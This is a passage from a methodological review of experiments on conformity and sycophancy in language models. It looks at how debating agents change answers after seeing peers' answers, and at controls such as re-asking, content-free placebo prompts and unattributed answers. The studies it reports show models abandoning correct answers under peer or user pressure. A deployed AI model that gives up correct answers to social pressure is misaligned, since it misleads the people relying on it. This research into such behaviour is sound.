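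The 36.98% is far above the 16.7% for the same request on GPQA-Diamond, mainly because Hao and colleagues selected questions on which copies of one model disagreed. The model's answers to such questions vary, so they are also likely to change when it answers again. In a smaller version of the main experiment, 39.24% of answers changed on the 105 GPQA-Diamond questions with disagreement. If no answer had changed on the other 93 questions, the rate over the whole set would have been about 21%.

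To find changes they could attribute to peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer under self-reflection. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition, a change they call strict conformity. In another 487 pairs, the agent adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the peers' reasoning.

Much of this conformity did no harm. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Self-reflection also produced more corrections (727) than new errors (452), so asking again raised individual accuracy by about five points.

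These counts understate how readily the agents accepted a correction. Of the 1,811 initially wrong answers that remained after self-reflection, 891 came from agents with no correct peer to follow. Among the other 920, 38% became correct. Of the 1,466 initially correct answers, 20% became wrong, but the agents that started out correct tended to have more peers who supported their answer. After adjusting for the number of supporting peers, Hao and colleagues found that 33% of wrong answers became correct and 24% of correct answers became wrong.

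Qu and colleagues found the opposite, that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The questions may explain part of the difference. In Hao and colleagues' adjusted comparison, another copy of the same model had already correctly answered every question that the model first got wrong, so the model was capable of answering them. Qu and colleagues could script a correct answer even for questions that the target model had no real chance of solving.

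### How much the baseline varies between models

Under self-reflection on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. These rates cover different questions because each model was tested on those where its own copies disagreed. Even so, the same number of changes after peer exposure would have to be interpreted very differently for the two models.

Qwen3-Plus also changed fewer answers when it saw its peers' answers (47.83%) than when it saw none. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have limited how much its own answers could vary. Subtracting the control rate would give Qwen3-Plus a peer effect of minus 26 points. Yet among the pairs that stayed stable under self-reflection, about 39% switched to a peer's answer (the strict-conformity rate), a higher share than for GPT-4o. The results differ because peers can prevent changes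 as well as cause them. Subtraction combines both effects, while the strict-conformity rate covers only pairs that were stable in the control and so leaves out any changes that peers prevented.

### Answers that pass the control by chance

Another problem with the strict-conformity rate is that an answer that stays the same in one control call may still be unstable. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a 20% chance of changing in any call, and peers have no influence. In the control, 200 change and 800 stay the same. In the peer condition, 160 of those 800 then change by chance. If those 160 new answers happen to match a peer's, the strict-conformity rate is 20%, even though peers caused none of the changes.

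Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a single control call can miss real influence, because it excludes agents that changed their answers by chance in the control but would also have followed their peers. The example shows that a single control call can also produce false positives.

Their published counts give some idea of how many. The table below combines them for the self-reflection and stance-only conditions.

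| | Kept the answer after seeing peers' answers | Changed it after seeing peers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the answer under self-reflection | 2,183 | 1,094 |
| Changed it under self-reflection | 581 | 1,342 |

If the peers' answers had no effect, the two conditions would be two runs of the same test, and about as many agents would change only in the first as only in the second. In fact, 1,094 changed only with peers and 581 only without them, so peers did have an effect. But if peers never prevented a change, at least about 581 of the 1,094 changes would be due to chance. If peers sometimes did prevent one, which seems likely for agents whose peers agreed with them, fewer would be due to chance. The 29.3% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the share of stable answers that changed because of peers, at least for the agents who passed the control.

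The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is easier to interpret. Only 84 of its 705 answers changed under self-reflection, so chance should account for at most about 84 changes in the stance-only condition. It had 136 cases of strict conformity, so at least 50 or so must have another cause.

Repeating the control call helps, but using the repeats to filter out unstable answers works only when some answers are more stable than others. If every answer has the same 20% chance of changing in each call, requiring five stable control calls leaves 328 of 1,000 answers, and 20% of those still change in the next call. If instead half of the answers never change and half have a 40% chance of changing in each call, filtering helps. After one control call, 15% of the remaining answers change in the next call, compared with only 3% after five.

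A model can repeat an answer many times without that answer being stable. Huang and Zhang point out that a model that gives the same verdict 21 times could still have a 13% chance of giving the opposite one. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), which studies pushback from users, restricts its main analysis to questions on which the model shows no uncertainty. On one set of medical questions, this lowered the rate at which Qwen 2.5 32B gave in from 52.3% to 48.9%. The paper attributes all the remaining cases to sycophancy, but some could come from uncertainty that the repeated answers did not reveal.

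A better way to use repetition is to select stable answers with one control call and then make a second control call. The share of selected answers that change in the second call estimates the share that would have changed without peers. In the example with 1,000 answers, 160 of the 800 selected answers would change in the second control call, the same number as in the peer condition, so the apparent conformity would disappear.

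### Changes to answers that no peer gave

Another check, which needs no additional calls, is to count the changes to an answer that none of the agent's peers gave, since the agent cannot have copied that answer from them. In the stance-only condition, 295 of the 2,436 changes were of this kind. Hao and colleagues' counts imply that 134 of the 295 came from agents that had kept their answer under self-reflection, or about 4% of all such agents.

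In another test, the researchers controlled the peers' answers. They used 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it in the self-reflection control. When all four peers gave other wrong answers, 5.6% of the agents switched to the correct answer, which no peer had suggested. They could have changed at random, or the disagreement could have prompted them to work through the question again.

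This check underestimates how often a change matches a peer's answer by chance when the peers are copies of the target model. An agent that changes its answer at random will tend to move to another answer its model often gives, and its copies are likely to have given that answer too, so a random change can look like adoption. Researchers could measure this by counting how often an agent under self-reflection switches to an answer that a peer had given but the agent had not seen.

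The same problem weakens what looks like clear evidence of group pressure. Among initially correct agents that had passed the control, 68.4% adopted a wrong answer when none of their four peers shared their answer, compared with 6.3% when three did. But the peers are copies of the same model, so an agent that disagrees with all four has probably given an unusual answer for that model. It may return to a more usual answer when asked again, whatever its peers say.

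Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found a similar pattern in debates between three agents running GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in various combinations. Agents most often gave up a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it, which Wynn and colleagues took as strong preliminary evidence of social influence. They had no condition in which the agents answered again without seeing one another's responses. Some of the isolated correct answers may have been lucky ones that the same agent would not have repeated.

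Varying the temperature provides some evidence that chance does not explain all of Hao and colleagues' result. On GPQA-Diamond, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the share of answers that changed under self-reflection from 39% to 47%, while the strict-conformity rate fell from 29% to 27%. If most strict conformity were random, it should have increased as the answers became less stable.

### Whether peers improved the group's answer

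Full-reasoning debate was also no more accurate than the self-reflection control. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote on the first answers was 76.22% accurate, and debate raised this to 77.35%. A vote after self-reflection also reached 77.35%, and debate used 57% more tokens. Relative to self-reflection, debate corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

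Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 3.7 points higher after debate than after self-reflection, but the vote did not improve. This can happen because a vote changes only when enough agents switch answers to change the majority. If four out of five agents are already right, correcting the fifth raises individual accuracy without changing the group's answer.

Hao and colleagues also tried to reduce conformity. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer, then told the top 20% not to change their answers merely because others had chosen differently. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Using only information available before the second round, they could predict which agents were likely to change their answers but not whether the change would help.

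### When a revision becomes detectable

Batra and colleagues also compared debate with re-asking, but measured when a new answer first becomes detectable. Three copies of a model debated questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety for three rounds at temperature 1. In the control, called reflection, the copies went through the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

For each response that changed an answer, the experimenters went back to the point where the model had read the prompt but had not yet written any reasoning. They made the model choose an option immediately and checked whether that choice matched the new answer it had given after reasoning.

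| Model | Changes already detectable in debate | Changes already detectable in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In debate, about half or more of the new answers were detectable before the agent wrote anything, while in reflection most appeared only as the agent reasoned. This is good evidence that the two kinds of revision differ, and that an agent's written reasoning in debate often follows a choice the model was already inclined to make.

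The gap between debate and reflection is weaker evidence of social influence. A model that must answer at once can pick one of the peers' answers from a debate prompt, while a reflection prompt contains only the model's old answer, which by definition differs from its final one. The same gap might appear if the prompt included a rival answer without attributing it to anyone.

These percentages are not comparable with Hao and colleagues' 29.3% because the denominators differ. Batra and colleagues measured the share of answer changes that were visible early, while Hao and colleagues measured the share of answers that changed after surviving self-reflection. A model that rarely revises its answers in debate could still score highly on the early-detection measure.

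In longer debates, peers also made answers more stable, as they had for Qwen3-Plus. Over twelve rounds, 70% of Llama groups made no changes after the first turn when they debated, compared with 14% when the agents reflected alone. The gap was smaller for Gemma (88% against 67%) and Qwen (90% against 80%). An agent that answers repeatedly on its own may keep switching between options, while agents in a debate soon agree, which leaves little reason to change. Counting changes over the whole debate could therefore make peer influence look smaller than it was.

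The effect on accuracy was again small. After three rounds, debate was 1.2 points more accurate than the initial majority vote for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher under debate than under reflection.

Batra and colleagues measure this loss of independence by the effective number of voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. Three agents count as three independent voters when ρ is 0 and as one when it is 1. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate reduced them to between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection.

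### A debate in which few answers change

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found far fewer changes than Hao and colleagues. Groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and others combined it with other GPT-5.6 models or with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In two-member debates, the models switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. In debates of either size, members still held their initial option on their last turn in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

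The models' stated agreement varied much more than their answers. Before each turn, Qian told the model to look for common ground, told it to test every position critically, or gave no instruction about tone. Models told to look for common ground reported strong agreement with the peer in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to be critical. Measuring influence by stated agreement would therefore have shown large effects even though the answers barely changed.

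Qian also secretly instructed some members to oppose whatever their peer had just argued. Those peers changed options in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates. Both rates include any changes that would have occurred without opposition, so the 1.3-point difference is more informative than the 7.7% alone. It suggests that an opposing argument had little effect on the chosen option, although it did make Qwen3.8-27B endorse its earlier reasoning less strongly.

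Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, the most important probably being how they selected questions. Hao and colleagues ran their second round only on the questions where copies of GPT-4o disagreed, which were a fifth of the total. If no answers to the other questions had changed, the rate over the full set would have been 7.8% under self-reflection and 9.9% in the stance-only condition, much closer to Qian's figures. Qian did not select for disagreement, and in many exchanges the models agreed from the start, so their peers gave them no reason to switch.

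The two studies also gave opposing instructions. Hao and colleagues asked every agent to reconsider. Qian asked each member to reply to its peer and then report its own position, adding that it should not change this position "merely because you were asked to report it". When a random sample of Hao and colleagues' initially correct, stable agents were told not to change their answers merely because of their peers, the share that changed fell from 25.5% to 21.4%. Such wording can therefore reduce the rate, but probably not from 47% to 5% by itself.

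Qian's models were also newer, and all of them reasoned before replying. Opinion questions, such as whether university matters more for boys, may also produce steadier answers than difficult factual ones because they involve no calculation errors for a model to correct. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Qian also didn't include a condition in which the models were only asked again, so some of the switches, which occurred in 4% to 5% of turns, may have had nothing to do with the debate.

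## Content-free placebo prompts

Peer context can add anything from a few lines to several pages to a prompt, so a re-ask control cannot show how much of a change in the answer comes from the added text itself. A content-free placebo measures that effect.

Early research on sycophancy faced the same problem. Researchers usually compare a model's accuracy with and without a user's opinion in the prompt and attribute any drop to the opinion, but the added words could also lower accuracy. One remedy is to leave the opinion unfinished, for example by writing "I think the answer is" with no option after it. This keeps nearly all the words, so any drop in accuracy that remains comes from the added text.

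### What a placebo must match and leave out

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) use the term "template confound" in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* for a feature of the prompt that changes along with the one being studied. Their example is SycEval, a benchmark in which a scripted user disputes the model's answer. SycEval's published results suggested that objections are more effective before the model answers than after. But in the two mildest versions, only the early objection named a rival answer. Gupta and colleagues wrote a late objection that also named one, which raised the share of replies matching that answer by 14 to 49 percentage points. Once both objections named a rival answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

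A placebo should therefore match the peer context in length, preferably counted in tokens, and in its number of lines and layout. Its position should match too, because moving text within a prompt can change a model's answers. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to reply with a single letter from the user's objection to the original question. On 36 questions that two models had both answered correctly, this raised the rate of giving in to the user by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B, although the wording also changed slightly. In a free-text test that kept the wording identical, moving a similar instruction lowered the rate by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and made no detectable difference for Qwen3-4B.

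The tone and the final request also need to match across conditions. In another of their tests, Qwen2.5-3B adopted the user's wrong answer in 43.5% of trials when the user asked for a "CONCISE response", and in 30.7% without that adjective. Removing three exclamation marks made little difference. It is safest to end every condition with exactly the same request, including any instruction about the reply's format.

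A placebo must not include a speaker or support any of the available answers. Even text added only for length can break this rule. To pad a user's objection, Gupta and colleagues added the sentence "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." Its length is within one token of the instruction it replaces. It would fail as a placebo for peer context because it has a speaker and suggests that the speaker has given the question more thought.

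Researchers can also vary the length of a message without changing the peer's estimate. Dhayalkar presented the same estimate in a 7-word message and a 21-word message. The longer one added that the participant was taking part in the same task that day, so the messages differed in how they described the peer as well as in length.

### A matched set for one question

Suppose a model has to say which planet has the shortest day, and the options are A (Earth), B (Saturn), C (Jupiter) and D (Mars). It correctly answers C. Every condition keeps this answer in the conversation and ends with "Please answer the question again." The conditions differ only in the text between the answer and this request.

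| Condition | Text before the final request |
|---|---|
| Re-ask | None |
| Neutral filler | Some notes about this page appear as follows. Line 1: The page is white. Line 2: The page is white. Line 3: The page is white. |
| Non-existent option | Some notes about this question appear as follows. Line 1: The answer is E. Line 2: The answer is E. Line 3: The answer is E. |
| Peer context | Other people have answered this question as follows. Person 1: The answer is B. Person 2: The answer is B. Person 3: The answer is B. |

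Each of the three added texts has 26 words and, in the prompt itself, four lines.

If the model changes its answer more often under the peer context than under the re-ask, neither chance nor the second request can fully explain the difference. Comparing the peer context with the neutral filler also removes the effects of length, a repeated line, and the greater distance between the question and the answer. The non-existent option tests whether answer-like wording makes the model change its answer even when it can't choose the option named. Any further change must come from the support for B or from the people who gave it. The placebos cannot separate these two explanations, but the unattributed-answer control can do so by replacing E with B in the third text.

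Both placebos have weaknesses. "The page is white" is odd in a prompt, and a model might treat it as an error. A sentence about how planets form would seem more natural, but it might help the model answer the question. The lines about E could suggest that none of the four options is right. Since the weaknesses differ, a researcher learns more from running both placebos than from running only one.

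### Hu and Qu's three baselines

Hu and Qu ran all four kinds of condition in July 2026. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from seven datasets. Three cover school science, academic knowledge and common misconceptions, with 500 questions each, and the other four have 250 reasoning problems each.

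The experiment uses the two-round format with greedy decoding. Hu and Qu read the model's most probable option letter before and after inserting a block of text. When the inserted text supports a wrong answer, they use the one to which the model gave the highest probability among the wrong options in the first reading.

The baseline conditions support no available answer.

| Inserted text | Harmful revision rate | Beneficial revision rate |
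|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check the answer | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six reminder lines | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six assertions of an option that does not exist | 15.2% | – |

When the six lines asserted a real but wrong option, the harmful revision rate was between 57% and 79%, depending on the source, so added text explains only a small part of that effect. It could explain a larger share of smaller effects. Replacing the request to double-check with the reminder lines raised the harmful revision rate by 9.4 points, while in Hao and colleagues' main experiment, seeing the peers' answers raised GPT-4o's rate of change by about 10 points. The models and measures differ, but a placebo can evidently have as large an effect as some peers do.

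The reminder lines, such as "Please review the question carefully", did not steer the models towards the wrong answer that peers would have supported; the probability of that answer fell by 2.5 percentage points on average. However, the lines nearly doubled the harmful revision rate.

A placebo can have an effect of its own, provided that the effect comes from features the peer context shares, because that is the effect the researcher wants to subtract. The reminders are a flawed placebo because they include a request to review the answer, which a list of peer answers does not. Hao and colleagues found that a one-sentence request to reconsider made GPT-4o change its answers considerably more often. If the same is true of Hu and Qu's models, subtracting the effect of the reminders would understate the peers' influence.

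The results for the non-existent option also suggest that length accounts for only part of the 19.7%. That prompt takes up six lines too, and its wording is much closer to that of the peer context, but it produced fewer harmful revisions (15.2%) than the reminders. The 15.2% may be too low, though, because Hu and Qu read only the probabilities of the real options. If a model would have written the non-existent letter, they recorded the most probable real letter, so a model that had accepted the false assertion could appear not to have changed its answer.

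The 10.3% baseline may be too high for peer context, which comes with no request to double-check. The gap between the two baselines also depends on the models and questions. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two of the datasets, the harmful revision rate was 7.5% after the request to double-check and 11.3% after the reminders, a gap of under 4 points.

### Neutral padding that changes decisions

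Hu and Qu's reminders concern the task of answering, but text with no apparent bearing on a decision can have an even larger effect, as Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) found in November in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*. They study social simulation, in which models play the parts of people. In their scenario, a model manages Hospital A's emergency supplies and must choose between transferring a batch to Hospital B and keeping it, while Hospital B's manager faces the same choice. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma: each hospital scores higher by keeping its batch, but both do better if both transfer than if neither does.

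The framework has five versions of the prompt. The minimal version gives the manager's role, choice and payoffs, and states whether a shared regional arrangement or separate local ones cover the hospitals' supplies. Neutral padding adds three sentences about office routine, such as "Staff review inventory totals during the supply office's scheduled afternoon meeting." Generic social background adds three sentences about the manager's assistants, director and fellow managers. The other two versions describe a shortage procedure that applies to the decision, and one of them adds that the manager's role requires following it. Each added block goes in the same position, in place of the others, so researchers can compare social text with non-social text of about the same length and with no added text.

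Greiche and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and presented the facts in four formats, including bullet points and a table. Averaging their published results over the formats and both supply arrangements gives these probabilities of a transfer:

| Added text | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 68% |
| Neutral padding | 13% | 79% |
| Generic social background | 29% | 59% |

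Three neutral sentences about stock records, added as padding, cut Sol's transfers by almost three quarters and made Terra's more likely. Sol was about 16 percentage points more likely to transfer with the social background than with this padding, but about 20 points less likely than with no added text. An experimenter without the padding condition would therefore have concluded that the social background reduced Sol's transfers rather than increased them.

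Neither comparison is clearly the right one. The padding is about keeping track of a hospital's own stock, which might make a model more likely to keep that stock. If so, the padding is not content-free, and subtracting its effect would introduce a new error. The padding's effect also varied with the prompt's format. When the prompt listed the facts in a table and the hospitals shared an arrangement, the padding reduced Sol's probability of a transfer from 94.8% to 0.4%. When one of the prose versions gave the same facts, the padding reduced it from 88.9% to 40.2%.

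This pilot tested one scenario on two related models, which answered without reasoning first, so the effects may differ in size on other tasks. Even so, it shows that researchers cannot assume that irrelevant-looking text is neutral.

Researchers can test whether a placebo text is neutral instead of assuming it. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) does this with a simulated population whose members report their trust in an institution before and after reading a text. The study treats any difference of less than half a point on the trust scale as negligible. The placebo text differed from no text by only 0.03 points at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.04 points at 0.5. Another text, meant to be mildly positive, had a negative effect, apparently because it described a problem, uncertainty and a passive institution.

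Setting a margin in this way is better than relying on the lack of a significant difference, which can result from too small a sample. In a conformity experiment, the test should also cover the flip rate, because an average change close to zero can hide changes in opposite directions.

### Filler that contains an answer

Long peer contexts, such as full written solutions, are the hardest to imitate. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave Qwen3-4B four attempted solutions to a competition mathematics problem and asked for its own answer. When all four solutions were wrong, the model was right 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when it solved the problem again without seeing any. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the wrong solutions with length-matched solutions to other problems, accuracy was also lower than for a fresh attempt, by 16.4 points.

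Of the 192 wrong answers that the model gave after reading the unrelated solutions, 104 matched an answer in one of those solutions, and the model had probably copied many of the 104 from there. This filler matched the wrong solutions in length but still contained answers, so its effect cannot be attributed to length alone, and the result does not show that the wrong solutions were harmless. The risk is greater in a multiple-choice experiment, because a worked solution to another question may end in "B", which is also an option in the current question.

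Added text can also change how much the model reasons. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 1,737 tokens when it read four wrong solutions to the same problem, compared with 8,310 when it started from scratch. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from less reasoning rather than from agreement with the solutions. Measuring the length of replies under the placebo would show whether the placebo also shortens them.

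### Generic text that supports the peer's answer

Hao and colleagues instead tested filler attached to a peer's wrong answer. They used 500 cases from 100 questions, chosen because GPT-4o had seemed likely to give up a correct answer on them. The model was shown a correct answer labelled as its own previous one, then a single peer's wrong answer, and was asked to answer again. The peer either stated only the wrong answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic text that did not help solve the problem, or gave a plausible but mistaken argument about the question.

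| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Mistaken argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Compared with the bare assertion, generic text raised the rate of adopting the wrong answer by 13.4 percentage points in GPT-4o, lowered it by 12.0 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and barely changed it in Qwen3-Plus (−1.4 points, 95% interval −5.6 to +3.2). All three models adopted the wrong answer more often after seeing the mistaken argument than after seeing the generic text.

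The generic text contains nothing about the subject of the question, but it is unsuitable as a placebo because it comes from a peer and supports one of the available answers. One example describes the peer's answer as "a reasonable and appropriate choice" with "no clear reason to exclude it". The text also adds about 130 tokens. The 13.4 points could therefore come from its length, its repeated endorsement, or its resemblance to an argument. The same features might work against the peer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example if the model gives less weight to an answer whose defence has no substance, but the experiment cannot show this.

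A better test of length would follow the bare assertion with general remarks about what makes a good answer, without applying them to any option. Comparing this version with the bare assertion would estimate the effect of extra words when a peer has already backed an answer. A placebo without an assertion cannot measure this effect, because extra words might either distract from an assertion or reinforce it.

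Even in GPT-4o, the effect of generic text was unstable. When Hao and colleagues repeated the four conditions with new calls and different materials on 145 selected cases, the generic text added 2.1 points over the bare assertion, with an interval from −4.0 to +8.8. They also compared three phrasings of the generic text, one on the same 145 cases and the other two on separately selected sets. Adoption ranged from 20% to 39%.

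The high rates for GPT-4o also have a simpler explanation. The "previous answer" in the prompt matched GPT-4o's actual original answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, GPT-4o had originally given the answer that the peer now supported, so adopting it may often have been a return to its original answer. The other two models received the same cases, built from GPT-4o's answers. This could explain part of the gap between the models, but not the differences between conditions within one model, because every condition used the same cases.

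### If no prompt is neutral

These failures suggest that a content-free placebo may be impossible. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, argue that every prompt has arbitrary features, such as the order and labels of the options, and that these affect the answer. They gave GPT-4 three randomly assembled sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They asked each question in 32 versions, varying the labels, the order, the wording of the comparison and whether the model had to explain its answer. GPT-4 chose the option listed first 63% of the time and the option labeled B over the one labeled C 74% of the time.

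Changing the prompt reduced some biases but increased others. Replacing letters with symbols weakened the preference for a label, but the share of first-listed choices rose from 54% to 73%. Asking for an explanation reduced the preference for the first option in GPT-4 but increased it in the older GPT-3. The least biased of the 32 prompts also differed between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. In Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), Toubia concludes that "no prompt is ever truly neutral". The models in the study are now old, but the padding results for GPT-5.6 suggest that newer ones have similar problems.

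Brucks and Toubia recommend combining many prompts instead of searching for a perfect one. When they took the majority answer across all 32 prompt versions, GPT-4 chose the second set 50.01% of the time and Llama 3.1 chose it 50.06%, close to the 50% expected with randomly assembled sets.

This remedy only partly works for placebos. It works for order and labels because each can be exactly reversed. If a model favours whatever comes first, swapping the two sets makes it favour the other set, and the errors cancel. A placebo such as "Please review the question carefully" or a sentence about stock records has no opposite, so averaging over five placebos gives the average effect of those five texts, and their errors may not cancel.

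Reporting the range of results across placebos avoids this problem. Suppose a model changes 30% of its answers under the peer context, and 10%, 15% and 20% under three different placebos. The peer context then produces 10 to 20 percentage points more change than the placebos, so it has an effect by all three comparisons. If the peer context had changed only 17% of the answers, the difference would range from −3 to +7 points, and the experiment would not show whether the peers increased the number of changes. Averaging the three placebos would hide this uncertainty, because the result would be a single increase of 2 points.

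The spread is only informative if the researcher chooses the placebos before seeing the results and makes them differ in ways that matter, such as topic, tone and resemblance to an answer. Five rewordings of one reminder would probably produce similar results and share the same flaw. Crainic, Yee and Koh apply a similar principle to simulated survey respondents in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. They list the prompts a researcher could reasonably defend, run them all, and calculate how much of the variation in the answers comes from each choice, including the model, the persona and the framing. A later analysis can also treat the wording as a random factor, which allows conclusions about untested placebos.

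Each model also needs its own placebo runs. The same padding moved Sol and Terra in opposite directions, so subtracting one model's placebo effect from the other's results would increase the error.

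## Separating the speaker from the answer being asserted

An unattributed-answer control helps show whether a model that switches to B after reading "Person 1: The answer is B" followed the person or would have taken the answer from any text that stated it. The control states B as many times as the peer context does, in the same position and with the same final request, but attributes it to no one. The source increment is how much more the model's answers change with the peer context than with this control. A content-free placebo can't separate the two explanations because it never states B.

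A baseline can resemble this control but still attribute the answer to speakers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which examines how a peer's identity affects conformity, has an "identity-neutral" baseline in which seven peers all give the same wrong answer. The prompt lists them as "Participant 1: C", "Participant 2: C" and so on. This removes information about what kind of peer answered, as the study requires, but every answer still comes from a participant, so the baseline cannot show the effect of the answer alone.

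### The same answer from four sources

Hu and Qu included the control in their main experiment. They asked each of six small open models a multiple-choice question, then inserted six lines supporting a wrong option and asked again. Four versions of the inserted text asserted the same option but differed in its source.

| Source | Example of a line | Introductory sentence | Harmful revision rate |
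|---|---|---|---|
| None | The answer is X. | The following text appeared before your final answer: | 66.5% |
| Numbered people | Person 1: The answer is X. | Other people have shared their answers: | 57.4% |
| Conversational peers | Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is X. | Other people discussed this question and shared their views: | 66.8% |
| Expert panel | Expert 1: The answer is X. | A panel of expert professors has shared their answers: | 79.4% |

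When the text named no speaker, two-thirds of the initially correct answers became wrong, compared with 10.3% when the models were only told to double-check. When the six unattributed lines asserted the correct answer, 63.1% of initially wrong answers became correct, compared with 55.5% when the lines were attributed to numbered people and 78.4% when they were attributed to the expert panel.

The averages hide large differences between models:

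| Model | No speaker | Numbered people | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% |

The source increment for the expert panel is positive in every model. For numbered people, it averages about minus nine points, but it is positive in Gemma and Llama and reaches minus 31 in Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the six models are from the Qwen family. Weighting each family equally would shrink the average to about minus four, so the negative average reflects Qwen more than language models in general.

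An increment can be negative because a label identifies the source of a claim as well as adding a person. Without a label, "The answer is B" can read as an established fact or part of an answer key, while attributing it to "Person 1" makes it one stranger's opinion. If the named source seems less reliable than the one the model would otherwise infer, the label weakens the claim. A negative increment is therefore compatible with a model that is highly sensitive to who is speaking.

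Hu and Qu considered a simpler explanation, that "Person 1:" weakens the answer by moving it further along the line. They point out that "Expert 1:" moves it equally far, yet the expert panel's rate is 22 points higher. This shows that position is not the main influence on the rates. Position could still lower the rate slightly under both labels, with the expert panel's authority more than offsetting the loss.

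### The expert panel's effect as a sum

Combining these results with the two baselines from the placebo experiment splits the expert panel's 79.4% into four parts.

| Step | Rate after the step | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to double-check its answer | 10.3% | 10.3 |
| Use six reminder lines instead | 19.7% | 9.4 |
| Use six unattributed assertions of the wrong answer instead | 66.5% | 46.8 |
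| Attribute the assertions to an expert panel | 79.4% | 12.9 |

The parts always add up to the total change because each step starts at the rate where the previous one ended, but their sizes depend on which intermediate conditions are chosen. If the placebo were the six lines asserting a non-existent option (15.2%) instead of the reminders, the added text would account for 4.9 points and the asserted answer for 51.3.

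The effect attributed to each part also depends on which part is added first. Suppose a researcher first mentioned an expert panel that gave no answer, and this raised the rate from 19.7% to 21%. Adding the panel's answer would then raise it to 79.4%, so the panel would account for 1.3 percentage points and the answer for 58.4, although the first and last conditions are the same as before. The expert framing has most of its effect in combination with an answer, because without one the model has nothing to follow. The Shapley value averages over both orders and would give the panel 7.1 points in this example. This is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and it isn't a more accurate measure of either part.

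Shares also depend on the scale. The panel's 12.9 points are 16% of the total rate and 19% of the rise above the double-check condition. But the unattributed lines had left only 33.5% of the initially correct answers intact, and 12.9 points is 39% of that remainder. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the unattributed rate was already 91.8%, no source could have added more than 8.2 points. By the average shift in probability onto the option that the lines supported, the panel looks more important still. The shift was 21.2 points with no speaker and 37.4 with the panel, so the expert framing supplied 43% of it. (This average must also cover questions that the models first got wrong, because the flips among correct answers alone would have produced a larger shift.)

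When the six unattributed lines asserted the *correct* answer, 25.7% of initially correct answers still became wrong, more than after the reminders. The models can't have been following the lines in these cases, so some answers evidently changed because the inserted text was disruptive, whatever it asserted. This complicates attributing the 46.8 points to the asserted answer. Fewer initially correct answers became wrong when the text came from conversational peers (16.2%) or experts (15.7%).

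Subtracting the rate under correct lines from the rate under wrong lines leaves the part that depends on which answer the lines assert. This difference is 40.8 points with no speaker, 32.6 with numbered people, 50.6 with conversational peers and 63.7 with the expert panel. Compared with the unattributed lines, conversational peers add almost 10 points and experts add 23, whereas in the raw rates they add practically zero and 13. The source therefore matters more than it appears to in the raw rates, though the unattributed answer still accounts for most of the effect.

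The expert framing also raises the harmful revision rate only when the experts agree. When three lines supported the wrong answer and three the correct one, the rate was 39.6% when the lines were attributed to experts and 44.3% when they had no speaker.

### Which features of the text matter

Hu and Qu varied the unattributed lines to see what the effect depends on.

| Version of the text | Harmful revision rate |
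|---|---|
| Six identical lines | 66.5% |
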